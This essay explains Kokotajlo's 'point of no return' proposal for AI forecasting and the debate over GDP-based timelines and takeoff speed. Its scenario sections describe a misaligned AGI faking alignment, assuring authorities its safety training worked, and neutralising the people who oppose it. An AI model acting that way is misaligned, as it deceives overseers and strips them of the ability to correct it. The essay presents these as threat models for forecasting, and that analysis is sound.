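# The AI point of no return: Daniel Kokotajlo's alternative to GDP growth for AI timelines

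## What did Kokotajlo propose, and what was it meant to replace?

In AI forecasting, the point of no return is the time at which people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in two posts, in October and December 2020, that forecasters should try to predict this date. Many forecasters at the time were trying to predict when AI would make the world economy grow much faster. Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies long-run dangers from AI. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts.

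Kokotajlo was concerned about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that might end up in control of the world. Anyone who wants to work against that danger has to decide how long to spend preparing. A doctorate takes years, and a research programme or a political movement may take longer. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) starts from conversations about careers. The shorter a person's AI timelines (forecasts of when some milestone in AI will arrive), the weaker the case for plans that take a long time to produce results, because the results may come too late to matter.

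Funders have the same problem. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), described its reasoning in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). It mainly wanted to know whether very powerful AI within 10 to 20 years was plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent. If so, it would put more money into AI risk and make more specific bets, since it could probably guess which institutions would build the technology. If the technology were 40 to 80 years off, slow projects such as work with high-school students would look better. The value of such advice depends on which event forecasters choose to date.

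### Growth as the yardstick

The usual choice was transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists several early definitions. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, required a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe's, from 2018, required radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power", and the definition from Gruetzemacher and colleagues required AI to replace people in at least half of economically useful work. Only the last definition sets a numerical threshold, which is hard to measure.

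Cotra tied the idea to world GDP, the total yearly output of the world economy, which the 2020 posts call gross world product or GWP. In a draft report she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. A system could therefore meet the definition even if regulation or slow adoption kept it out of most workplaces and recorded growth did not change. She told Filan that she deliberately defined the technology by its impact to avoid arguments about whether it would be one program or many, or whether a machine could love. She admitted that this made the definition somewhat less concrete.

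An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which gives the figures below. The range in the third row is how Open Philanthropy restated Cotra's definition in yearly terms.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Where the figure comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | the world economy at its usual pace |
| 19% | 4 years | the slower doubling in Christiano's test |
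| 20–30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years | Cotra's definition in yearly rates |
| 32% | 2.5 years | Cotra's definition as a doubling time |
| 100% | 1 year | the faster doubling in Christiano's test |

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used growth to measure something else: takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects on the world. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days, but it was seldom clear what would count as the start or the finish. In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Takeoff would be slow by this test if growth rose from 3% to at least 19% for several years before reaching 100%, but not if it jumped straight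 from 3% to 100%. A slow takeoff in this sense can still last only a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

Christiano cared about this for strategic reasons. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* he contrasted plans for a world "where everything is already going crazy" with plans for a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive advantage. He expected the first world, because he thought weaker AI should raise growth to, say, 50% before stronger AI could double output in a year. He also thought growth was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones. Kokotajlo's main disagreement is with that last claim.

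The third measure came from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), which fitted a model to estimates of world GDP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 10,000 BCE, some 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each. By 2019, world output was about $74 trillion (both figures are in 1990 dollars). Growth has tended to speed up as the economy has got larger, so a curve with a fixed doubling time fits badly. A curve of the form A/(T − t)^k fits much better, where t is the current year and T is a fixed future date. The growth rate on this curve is k/(T − t) a year, so both the growth rate and output rise without limit as t approaches T.

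Roodman added randomness to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and got a median of 2047 for T, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He called the infinity "an impossible future" and drew a looser lesson, that a system whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could explode or collapse. His simple curve passes through $500 trillion ten years before T and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which makes k about 1.8. That implies growth of roughly 18% a year in 2037, but it also implies about 6% in 2019, around twice the real figure. A later version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), keeps the median of 2047 and contrasts it with the more ordinary expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

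Kokotajlo turned Roodman's model into an AI forecast in *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* (2020), by laying a ruler on Roodman's chart. On the median path, world GDP doubles between about 2037 and 2040. Cotra had said that if transformative AI arrived in a given year, the economy would more than double within the next four, so her definition puts its arrival at around 2037. Kokotajlo told readers not to rely on this result. The model predicts a growth explosion in 2014 when fitted to data up to 1980, in 2031 with data up to 2000, and in 2047 with data up to 2019. The predicted date has stayed about 30 years away for decades, which Kokotajlo compared to the joke about fusion power.

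These measures were appealing because world GDP is a public number that nobody in AI produces, and because it allows comparison with the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) ran Christiano's test on historical estimates and found only two apparent cases of anything faster than a slow takeoff, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one before that. Kokotajlo was its corresponding author, so he had worked with the measure himself. A doubling of world output is also hard to reinterpret as something milder, unlike a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Cotra recalled in a later interview with 80,000 Hours that about seven in ten members of a conference panel expected AI able to do everything humans can do by 2030, while eight in ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed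 some of them, they described a much milder version of such AI.

A drawback of the growth-based definition is that two forecasters who agree exactly about what AI will be able to do in 2035 can give very different dates for transformative AI because they disagree about economics. Informed people's estimates of AI's peak effect on growth, as cited in the same interview, ran from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. Cotra herself forecast a capability, saying that AI would probably beat any human expert at work done remotely from a computer in the early 2030s.

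### The October 2020 post

The phrase "AI takeover" suggests AI systems in firm political control, giving people orders and holding a monopoly on violence. Kokotajlo thought this was the wrong event to plan around, because the outcome could be settled well before such control was visible. He proposed planning around the date when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which he said might come years before milestones such as a four-year doubling of world GDP or the deployment of superhuman AI. He worded the threshold slightly differently in places, writing in the October post of having "significantly less influence" over the future than before, and in the December post of losing most of the ability to reduce AI risk.

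Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a developer has a superhuman AI system that can act on its own, but has not released it. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. They will deploy misaligned systems, which can be opposed only with another misaligned system. The AI takeover might take years, but Kokotajlo considers it already too late to prevent. Growth statistics would show nothing unusual, because the system has not yet done any work in the economy.

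In another example, the loss comes through ordinary politics, with no superhuman system involved. Many weak and narrow AI programs have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or to keep AI out of positions of power. People concerned about the risk wish they had done the research earlier, or built a movement while the opposition was still small. Economic growth might well have begun to rise by then, so this case is less of a problem for the economic measures than the previous one.

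In the remaining example, AI is still unimpressive at most things but very good at persuasion, and the factions with the most money and data have the best tools. Public argument becomes so tribal that no government or AI company will take AI risk seriously. Kokotajlo also allowed for a version in which the community working on it breaks up or gets worse at finding the truth.

That last variant shows that the "we" in his definition refers to people working to reduce AI risk, a small group in 2020, and not to humanity. If the group collapsed or people stopped listening to it, its point of no return would have passed, even if some government could still change course for its own reasons. This narrow meaning suits career advice, which depends on what a particular person can still achieve. It is less suitable for describing when humanity can no longer change the outcome, though the group's point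 of no return is easy to confuse with humanity's.

Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had already made the same point about existential risks, which are threats of extinction or of a collapse with no recovery. Ord mentioned climate change, where the effects arrive long after the emissions that cause them, and advised giving more attention to "the time of action" than to the time of the event itself. Kokotajlo allowed that influence might disappear gradually over several years rather than on a single day, and that the process might already have started. People later disputed whether such a loss has a date at all. In a subsequent note, he separated AI-induced points of no return from those with other causes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. AI forecasts should concern only the first kind, but someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider both.

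### Six uses of GDP

The December post, Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), turned this into a criticism of common practice. He labelled it a strong opinion, lightly held. World GDP, he argued, is "only tenuously and noisily connected" to what forecasters care about: the point of no return could come years before growth speeds up, years after, or anywhere in between, though he thought there was a good chance of its coming first. He listed six uses of GDP that he rejected, or that he thought needed a warning attached:

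1. Cotra's definition of transformative AI, as the milestone for timelines. He considered it much better than another common choice, the first year in which world GDP actually doubles.
2. Christiano's test, as the definition of slow takeoff.
3. Roodman's projection, as a forecast of transformative AI in 2037. Kokotajlo expected Roodman to agree with him on this one.
4. The argument that growth has stagnated over the past century or so, that the long acceleration is therefore over, and that transformative AI is very unlikely.
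5. The argument that progress is usually continuous, so anyone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to world growth of 8% a year by 2025.
6. The argument that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to world output.

The last three matter more in practice than the definitions, because each treats the absence of a boom as evidence that there is plenty of time. The fifth is the most exact. Growth of 8% doubles output in nine years, so on that reasoning a forecaster with short timelines had to either expect an economic boom within five years of the post or give up the timelines. Kokotajlo answered that a forecaster could consistently hold short timelines without expecting that boom.

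Kokotajlo also proposed a replacement for the GDP-based definition of takeoff speed. He would call a takeoff slower to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before the first major point of no return: small AI failures give warning of larger ones, the leading systems differ from one another, many more people are alarmed, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange. He conceded that these conditions can't be measured as precisely as a doubling of output, but said he would rather work on making them more precise than keep a precise definition of the wrong thing.

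## Why might the point of no return come before growth speeds up?

Kokotajlo argued that improvements in AI would cause both faster world GDP growth and an AI-induced point of no return. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* considers other things that could raise growth, such as space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and finds it unlikely that any of them will do so within about twenty years. Robots might, but only because AI had given them better vision and movement. Kokotajlo therefore thought that predicting AI by extrapolating GDP was a mistake, like predicting fossil fuel use from the trend in global temperature.

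Each event needs AI with certain abilities, and follows after some lag once those abilities exist. If A is the date when the abilities arrive and L is the lag, the point of no return comes first when

A(no return) + L(no return) < A(growth) + L(growth).

The two events coincide only if the abilities arrive at about the same time and the lags are about equal, or if the differences cancel out. Kokotajlo thought anyone who expects them to coincide has to show why, since "variance and uncertainty are on my side".

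Kokotajlo's 2020 post mostly defends the weaker claim that GDP is a noisy proxy for the point of no return. In a later review of the post, published with the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he went further, writing that the point of no return "will probably come before" growth speeds up and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does.

Uncertainty about the lags supports the weak claim, because the less anyone knows about them, the less a forecast of one event helps in predicting the other. It doesn't support the strong claim, because it makes a long gap more likely in both directions. Someone with no idea which event comes first should give roughly even odds. To argue that the point of no return probably comes first, Kokotajlo needs reasons to think that the abilities behind it will arrive earlier, or take effect faster, than those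 behind an economic boom.

### How influence could disappear before a boom

Kokotajlo offered several reasons. One is the classic fast takeoff, in which all the strategically important abilities are closely related. AI goes from doing nothing important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth would speed up shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning.

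The point of no return could also come first because of cost. New abilities tend to appear first in AI that is very expensive to run, and the price then falls. AI can't automate a large share of jobs until it is cheaper than the people who do them, but a political adviser can be worth a much higher price. Kokotajlo imagined a faction that relies on one very capable system costing a million dollars a day. A government could pay that for help in winning a war, but no employer would pay it to replace an office worker.

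Even cheap AI would need time to change the economy. Companies would have to design and test new products, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms that have already paid their fixed costs. Kokotajlo suspected that AI could affect politics and war sooner. He cited the speed of some European conquests, though he admitted that wars are often slow too.

Kokotajlo argued that a misaligned AI might at first only have to neutralise its opposition, rather than take over anything, because its position would then improve with time. In 2020, he described that opposition as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. If the AI's safety training had failed, it could tell the authorities that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying anyway. A company or government that dismisses the risk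 could also use its latest systems to win the argument, even if the AI had no goals of its own. The scenario depends heavily on the opposition being weak, because if governments and large institutions took up the critics' concerns, neutralising the opposition would take longer and might require much more capable AI.

Some of the scenarios involve technology that could raise growth but doesn't. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research off the market. Kokotajlo later added the possibility, which he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that regulation might keep AI from transforming the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. Yudkowsky's example was vaccines, which take far less time to design than to get approved. Christiano replied that some countries might refuse to build things, but the whole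 world probably wouldn't. He expected AI to affect factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, where one permissive country could do a lot.

The period before the point of no return could still be useful under this kind of regulation. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* points out that rules that keep AI out of housing and medicine probably wouldn't keep it out of AI safety research. Researchers could have years of help from strong AI tools while GDP growth looked ordinary.

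Finally, causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo thought that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. When a reader objected that every country is already trying to make the future richer, Kokotajlo explained that he meant raising growth to a noticeably higher rate, such as 9% a year or more.

He also argued that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one happens before growth speeds up. This supports the strong claim, because only the earliest point of no return matters. If three scenarios were independent and each had a 30% chance of happening before growth sped up, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But Kokotajlo's scenarios aren't independent. Several assume that growth will take years to respond to new AI, and if that assumption is wrong,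 all of those scenarios become less likely.

### The fork argument

Kokotajlo sketched a shorter argument meant to work however AI develops. If the strategically important abilities arrive together, a fast takeoff is more likely, and GDP is useless as a measure because it moves too late. If they arrive at different times, the abilities that speed up the economy could come before or after those that cause a point of no return, so GDP is still a poor proxy.

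The argument's weakness is in its first half, which assumes that abilities that arrive together must arrive suddenly. Many abilities could improve together over ten years, with each generation of AI somewhat better at running both a factory and a political campaign. If companies adopted each generation quickly, growth would rise along with the danger, and GDP would be a fairly good guide. This is close to the future Christiano expects.

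The second half also has a gap, because abilities that arrive separately might still arrive in a predictable order. If economically useful AI reliably came about three years before dangerous AI, a forecaster could date the boom and add three years. So GDP could be a useful proxy as long as the time between the two events is fairly stable. Kokotajlo has given reasons to doubt that it would be, but they come from the scenarios, and the fork adds little to them.

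### When growth hides the loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the opposite danger, in which growth accompanies people's loss of influence and makes it harder to notice. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and governments depend on their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI deliberately seeking power.

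In the milder version, people keep getting richer. They might live on investments, government payments or a basic income while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. The economy would look healthy, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". Trying to fix the problem by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money could make it worse, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

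If this is how things go, growth might speed up well before the point of no return, which counts against Kokotajlo's strong claim. But it supports his weak claim, because faster growth would be an ambiguous signal that most people would take as good news. Kulveit and colleagues argue from how institutions have worked so far, but nobody has seen an economy that barely needs human labour. They are also concerned with all of humanity losing influence, and people trying to reduce AI risk could lose theirs earlier in the same process.

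### How the order depends on deployment

Whether the point of no return comes before growth speeds up can depend on how long AI takes to spread through the economy. Suppose that AI able to raise growth exists in year 0 but takes six years to spread. AI able to neutralise its opposition arrives in year 4 and does so within six months. The point of no return then comes in year 4.5, a year and a half before growth speeds up, even though the economically useful AI came four years earlier. If that AI took one year to spread instead of six, growth would speed up first, in year 1.

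| Illustrative figures | Slow deployment | Fast deployment | Fast deployment, faster research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to raise growth exists | year 0 | year 0 | year 0 |
| Time it takes to spread | 6 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Growth speeds up | year 6 | year 1 | year 1 |
| AI able to neutralise opposition exists | year 4 | year 4 | year 0.25 |
| Time it takes to do so | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
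| Point of no return | year 4.5 | year 4.5 | year 0.75 |

Christiano's objection is, in effect, that the second column is more realistic than the first. According to Kokotajlo's review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed. With fast deployment in the example, growth would be unusually high for three and a half years before the point of no return. At 20% a year, output would rise by about 89% in that time, nearly the doubling that Christiano's test requires.

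Kokotajlo found this helpful but wrote that it had not significantly changed his position, and asked for more people to argue Christiano's side. The review contains no detailed rebuttal, but one of his scenarios suggests an answer. He imagined AI research tools improving so quickly that, by the time one generation had raised growth above 3% a year, researchers had already built several better ones, at least one of which might be able to cause a point of no return very quickly. In the third column, deployment takes only a year, but the dangerous AI arrives after three months, so the point of no return still comes first.

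Whether the point of no return comes before growth speeds up therefore depends on how fast AI spreads compared with how fast it improves. Christiano's objection is strongest for software, which a company can update for all its customers at once, and weaker for factories, power plants and anything else that people have to build or license. If AI speeds up research much more than it speeds up construction, Kokotajlo's order becomes more likely.

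### Does Cotra's definition avoid the problem?

Cotra's definition of transformative AI allows for slow deployment, because it assumes that people use the AI wherever it is profitable. In her interview with Filan, she said she was estimating when it would become affordable to train a single model that could be transformative if people ran many copies of it. In the example above, her milestone falls in year 0 in every column. Somebody who planned around it would be four and a half years early in the first column, and would not miss the point of no return while waiting for GDP growth to speed up. Open Philanthropy took a similar approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, in its later report on takeoff speeds. The report covers the tasks AI could "readily" perform, assuming that organisations would find it profitable to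 make the necessary engineering and workflow changes.

So lag is a problem for using the date when growth actually speeds up, but mostly not for Cotra's definition. Hoarding and regulation are less of a problem for her definition too. But AI that is extremely persuasive and mediocre at most work could still cause a point of no return without meeting her definition, because it couldn't multiply growth by ten. The system that costs a million dollars a day might not meet it either, because there would be few places where using it was profitable.

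A reviewer of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* recommended keeping her method but using it to forecast the AI-induced point of no return instead of transformative AI. The new target is harder to specify in practice, because Cotra could start from a virtual worker that does remote jobs about as well and as cheaply as a person, but there is no equally natural starting point for AI that can make its critics irrelevant.

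### Takeoff speed

Kokotajlo defined slow takeoff by five conditions during the crucial period, his name for the time before the first major point of no return. The conditions are warning shots, heterogeneity, risk awareness, multipolarity and craziness. They affect what people can do in that period. For example, if the leading AI systems are all fine-tuned copies of one model, they are likely to share its flaws. Kokotajlo liked that his definition allows some conditions to hold without others. The world might be very alarmed about AI while a single project was far ahead, and a measure based on one doubling of GDP can't show that.

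He expected these conditions to be correlated with Christiano's test, but not very strongly, and gave two scenarios where they differ. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes the first as a slow takeoff with fast GDP acceleration. Useful AI takes several years to reach the wider economy. Meanwhile, weaker systems make a lot of money, though an industry can earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year and still be less than 1% of world output. There are plenty of warning shots, and everyone is alarmed. Then a developer creates an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and it quickly neutralises its opposition. Soon afterwards, AI research speeds up so much that growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. Under Christiano's test, this would count as a fast takeoff, although people had years of warning.

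In the other scenario, a government joins with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. Together they build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is bad at recognising and handling objects but good at science and at predicting what people will do, and it soon neutralises its opposition. The economy changes slowly because the AGI is expensive and the government has restricted what it can do. Those restrictions may even have persuaded the government that the AGI was safe. World GDP then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, although the point of no return passed with little warning.

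Both scenarios depend on particular assumptions about lags and costs, so they show that the test can fail, but not how often. The test can also fail under much more ordinary conditions. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI can improve steadily for years while its part is too small to matter, then very quickly come to dominate total output.

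Whether that happens depends on how fast AI's part grows, as someone worked out in a reply to the same post. Suppose people's output stays near 100 while AI's output triples every year. The first one-year doubling happens when AI's output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, the total rose from about 101 to 200. A little growth in people's output would make that a full doubling, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If AI's output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI's output is only 12.5, and the total has risen by 12.5% over the previous four years. Takeoff is then fast by the same test, even though AI's output grows at a constant rate throughout.

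A commenter, Ofer, proposed adding foreseeability to Kokotajlo's five conditions. It would hold unless someone creates AI with a transformative ability while most actors, weighted by influence, think such AI is very unlikely to exist within a year. Ofer also disliked the term "warning shot", because a real warning shot is a deliberate threat. Kokotajlo agreed about the term and liked the proposal, but wondered whether to merge foreseeability with warning shots and risk awareness into one question about how surprised the relevant people are. One reason to keep it separate is that it is easier to check than most of the other conditions. Researchers could ask governments and AI companies each year what they expect AI to be able to do in the next twelve months, then compare the answers with what happens.

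## Do history and current economic data support the argument?

Kokotajlo looked for a precedent in European colonialism. In the year 1000, nobody could have known whether Western culture, Eastern culture or neither would dominate the world. By 1700, according to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The outcome was by then fairly clear, and people outside Europe could do little to change it. In Kokotajlo's terms, they had passed a point of no return. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world GDP started to climb steeply only around 1850, about 150 years after that point.

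Christiano had said slow takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, a 150-year gap shrinks to between 18 months and 15 years. Kokotajlo also pointed out that the European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other, so he doubted that rivalry between misaligned AIs would protect humans.

Kokotajlo warned readers not to rely heavily on the analogy, partly because it has no obvious counterpart to an AI alignment failure. It is also unclear which technology AI corresponds to. He suggested that computers and the internet might correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine.

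The date of 1700 is also questionable, because the Mughal Empire then ruled most of India and the Qing dynasty ruled China. Britain took control of Bengal after 1757 and forced China to open more ports in 1842, when the Industrial Revolution was well under way. The analogy works better for the Americas than for much of Asia, where the loss of control and the rise in growth came closer together.

### Had growth already sped up by 1700?

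In the comments on another copy of the post, a reader objected that European economies were already growing unusually fast by 1700. The reader was almost certainly Christiano, since Kokotajlo's later review mentions that "Paul also had an objection to my historical precedent". The objection was based on population figures, and Kokotajlo replied with a series for world output. The table's last column gives averages calculated from that series, which he quoted only up to 1700.

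| Average yearly growth | UK population | Spanish population | World population | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% | – |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, while common estimates of the actual increase are closer to 50-fold. After 1500, growth in the UK nearly tripled and world population growth doubled. Someone watching these numbers would have seen signs of change long before 1850.

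Kokotajlo replied that the signs were hard to read at the time. In his series, world output grew by 0.27% a year in the 1500s, slowed to 0.12% in the first half of the 1600s and then rose to 0.40%. It had grown faster, at 0.47%, between 1300 and 1350. He had attributed that earlier growth to recovery from disasters, and he thought an observer could have explained away later growth the same way until about 1700, by which time, he said, the point of no return had already passed.

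The objector responded by averaging over a period long enough to include both the disasters and the recoveries. Measured this way, Kokotajlo's own series supports the objection, because average growth in world output rose from 0.10% to 0.27% after 1500. So the two sides don't disagree only because one uses population and the other uses output. Spain fits Kokotajlo's account better. It conquered the largest American empires in the 1500s, yet its population grew only slightly faster in the two centuries after 1500 than before.

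The objector also gave a modern version of the historical pattern, in which US output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. The world starts to look obviously strange during the second doubling, but a cautious observer accepts that the economy has entered a new phase only at the end of it. The objector wouldn't find this surprising, and said that if Kokotajlo considered it typical, the two of them might not disagree about anything. But a seven-year doubling means growth of about 10% a year, which would be very noticeable in a rich country. Kokotajlo suggested that if the growth followed a pandemic or an economic crisis, respectable economists might still call it catch-up growth until about the fifth year.

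Kokotajlo conceded that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, since growth will probably speed up there first. He also conceded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for scenarios with a wide gap between faster growth and the point of no return. He still found such scenarios plausible, but the case for them now rests mainly on his arguments about AI.

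### New technology can slow growth at first

Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, made a stronger historical argument. He pointed out that technological revolutions generally come before the productivity growth they cause. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and computers, which have uses throughout the economy. Companies have to reorganise before they can use these technologies well, which is expensive, so the first effect of a major invention may be lower output, productivity and employment.

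Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose productivity gains came late. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for a large electric motor gained fairly little. The larger gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout to suit. Stephen Messer (2026) similarly argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the productivity figures won't show a boom from AI until companies stop cutting costs and start building.

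Kokotajlo called Barnett's comment "an excellent point". It gives him a reason, independent of any particular AI scenario, to expect a long deployment lag, and it suggests that early economic data could even point in the wrong direction. But armies and government departments also have to reorganise around new technology, so a political or military takeover that works through them might be slow too. The lag helps his argument most where AI causes a point of no return without much reorganisation, for example by persuading a few powerful people to ignore its critics.

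### AI progress and output in 2026

By late 2026, AI was improving much faster than when Kokotajlo wrote his posts. The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent about eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

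Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

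Other measurements support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to past results, then compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of its four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

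Economic growth has shown no comparable change. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) put the current rate at about 2% a year.

In 2020, Kokotajlo rejected the argument that anyone expecting transformative AI by 2032 should also expect world growth of 8% by 2025. World growth came nowhere near that, so someone who accepted the argument should have concluded that transformative AI was further off. But AI progress sped up, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. The matter isn't settled, since transformative AI may still not arrive by 2032, but the lack of a boom has so far been a poor guide to how fast AI would improve.

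Another explanation for the flat growth figures is that AI is less useful at work than its test scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on test scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He looked at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. The test-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and much office work isn't well specified.

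The two explanations have different consequences for Kokotajlo's argument. If AI is already good enough and companies are slow to use it, AI able to cause a point of no return could arrive well before a boom. If AI is still bad at messy work, a boom may require better AI. A point of no return may require the same improvements, because influencing a government is also messy work.

### Why better AI might not bring a boom

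Many people in the AI industry expect a boom soon. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said AI could raise growth to about 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year.

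Moll and Imas say an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. For people to be twice as rich by then, growth only has to be 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, they would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

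They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, adding more machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can replace the workers, that limit weakens or disappears, and growth can explode. Moll and Imas argue that this would require five things to be true in practice:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
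2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI has automated.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose 20% of spending goes on goods AI has automated, and their output grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is then about 7.6%. But if the automated goods become so cheap that they make up only 5% of spending, total growth falls to about 3.4%, even though AI is improving as fast as before. People would be spending most of their money on things AI can't fully produce, such as scarce physical goods or services they want from another person.

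The economists Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If they are right, growth may not reach Kokotajlo's threshold of about 9% a year until about 2040, if at all, and an AI-induced point of no return could come first.

Some of the obstacles they describe would slow growth without making AI much safer. A lack of customers could prevent a boom, but it wouldn't stop an AI from misleading a government. Serious cyberattacks could hold growth down while the danger increased. The fifth condition is different, because if AI fails to automate research, both the boom and the point of no return are likely to come later.

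Economists and people in the AI industry have made little progress in resolving their disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that they remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground. It suggests that their starting beliefs may matter more than their beliefs about AI.

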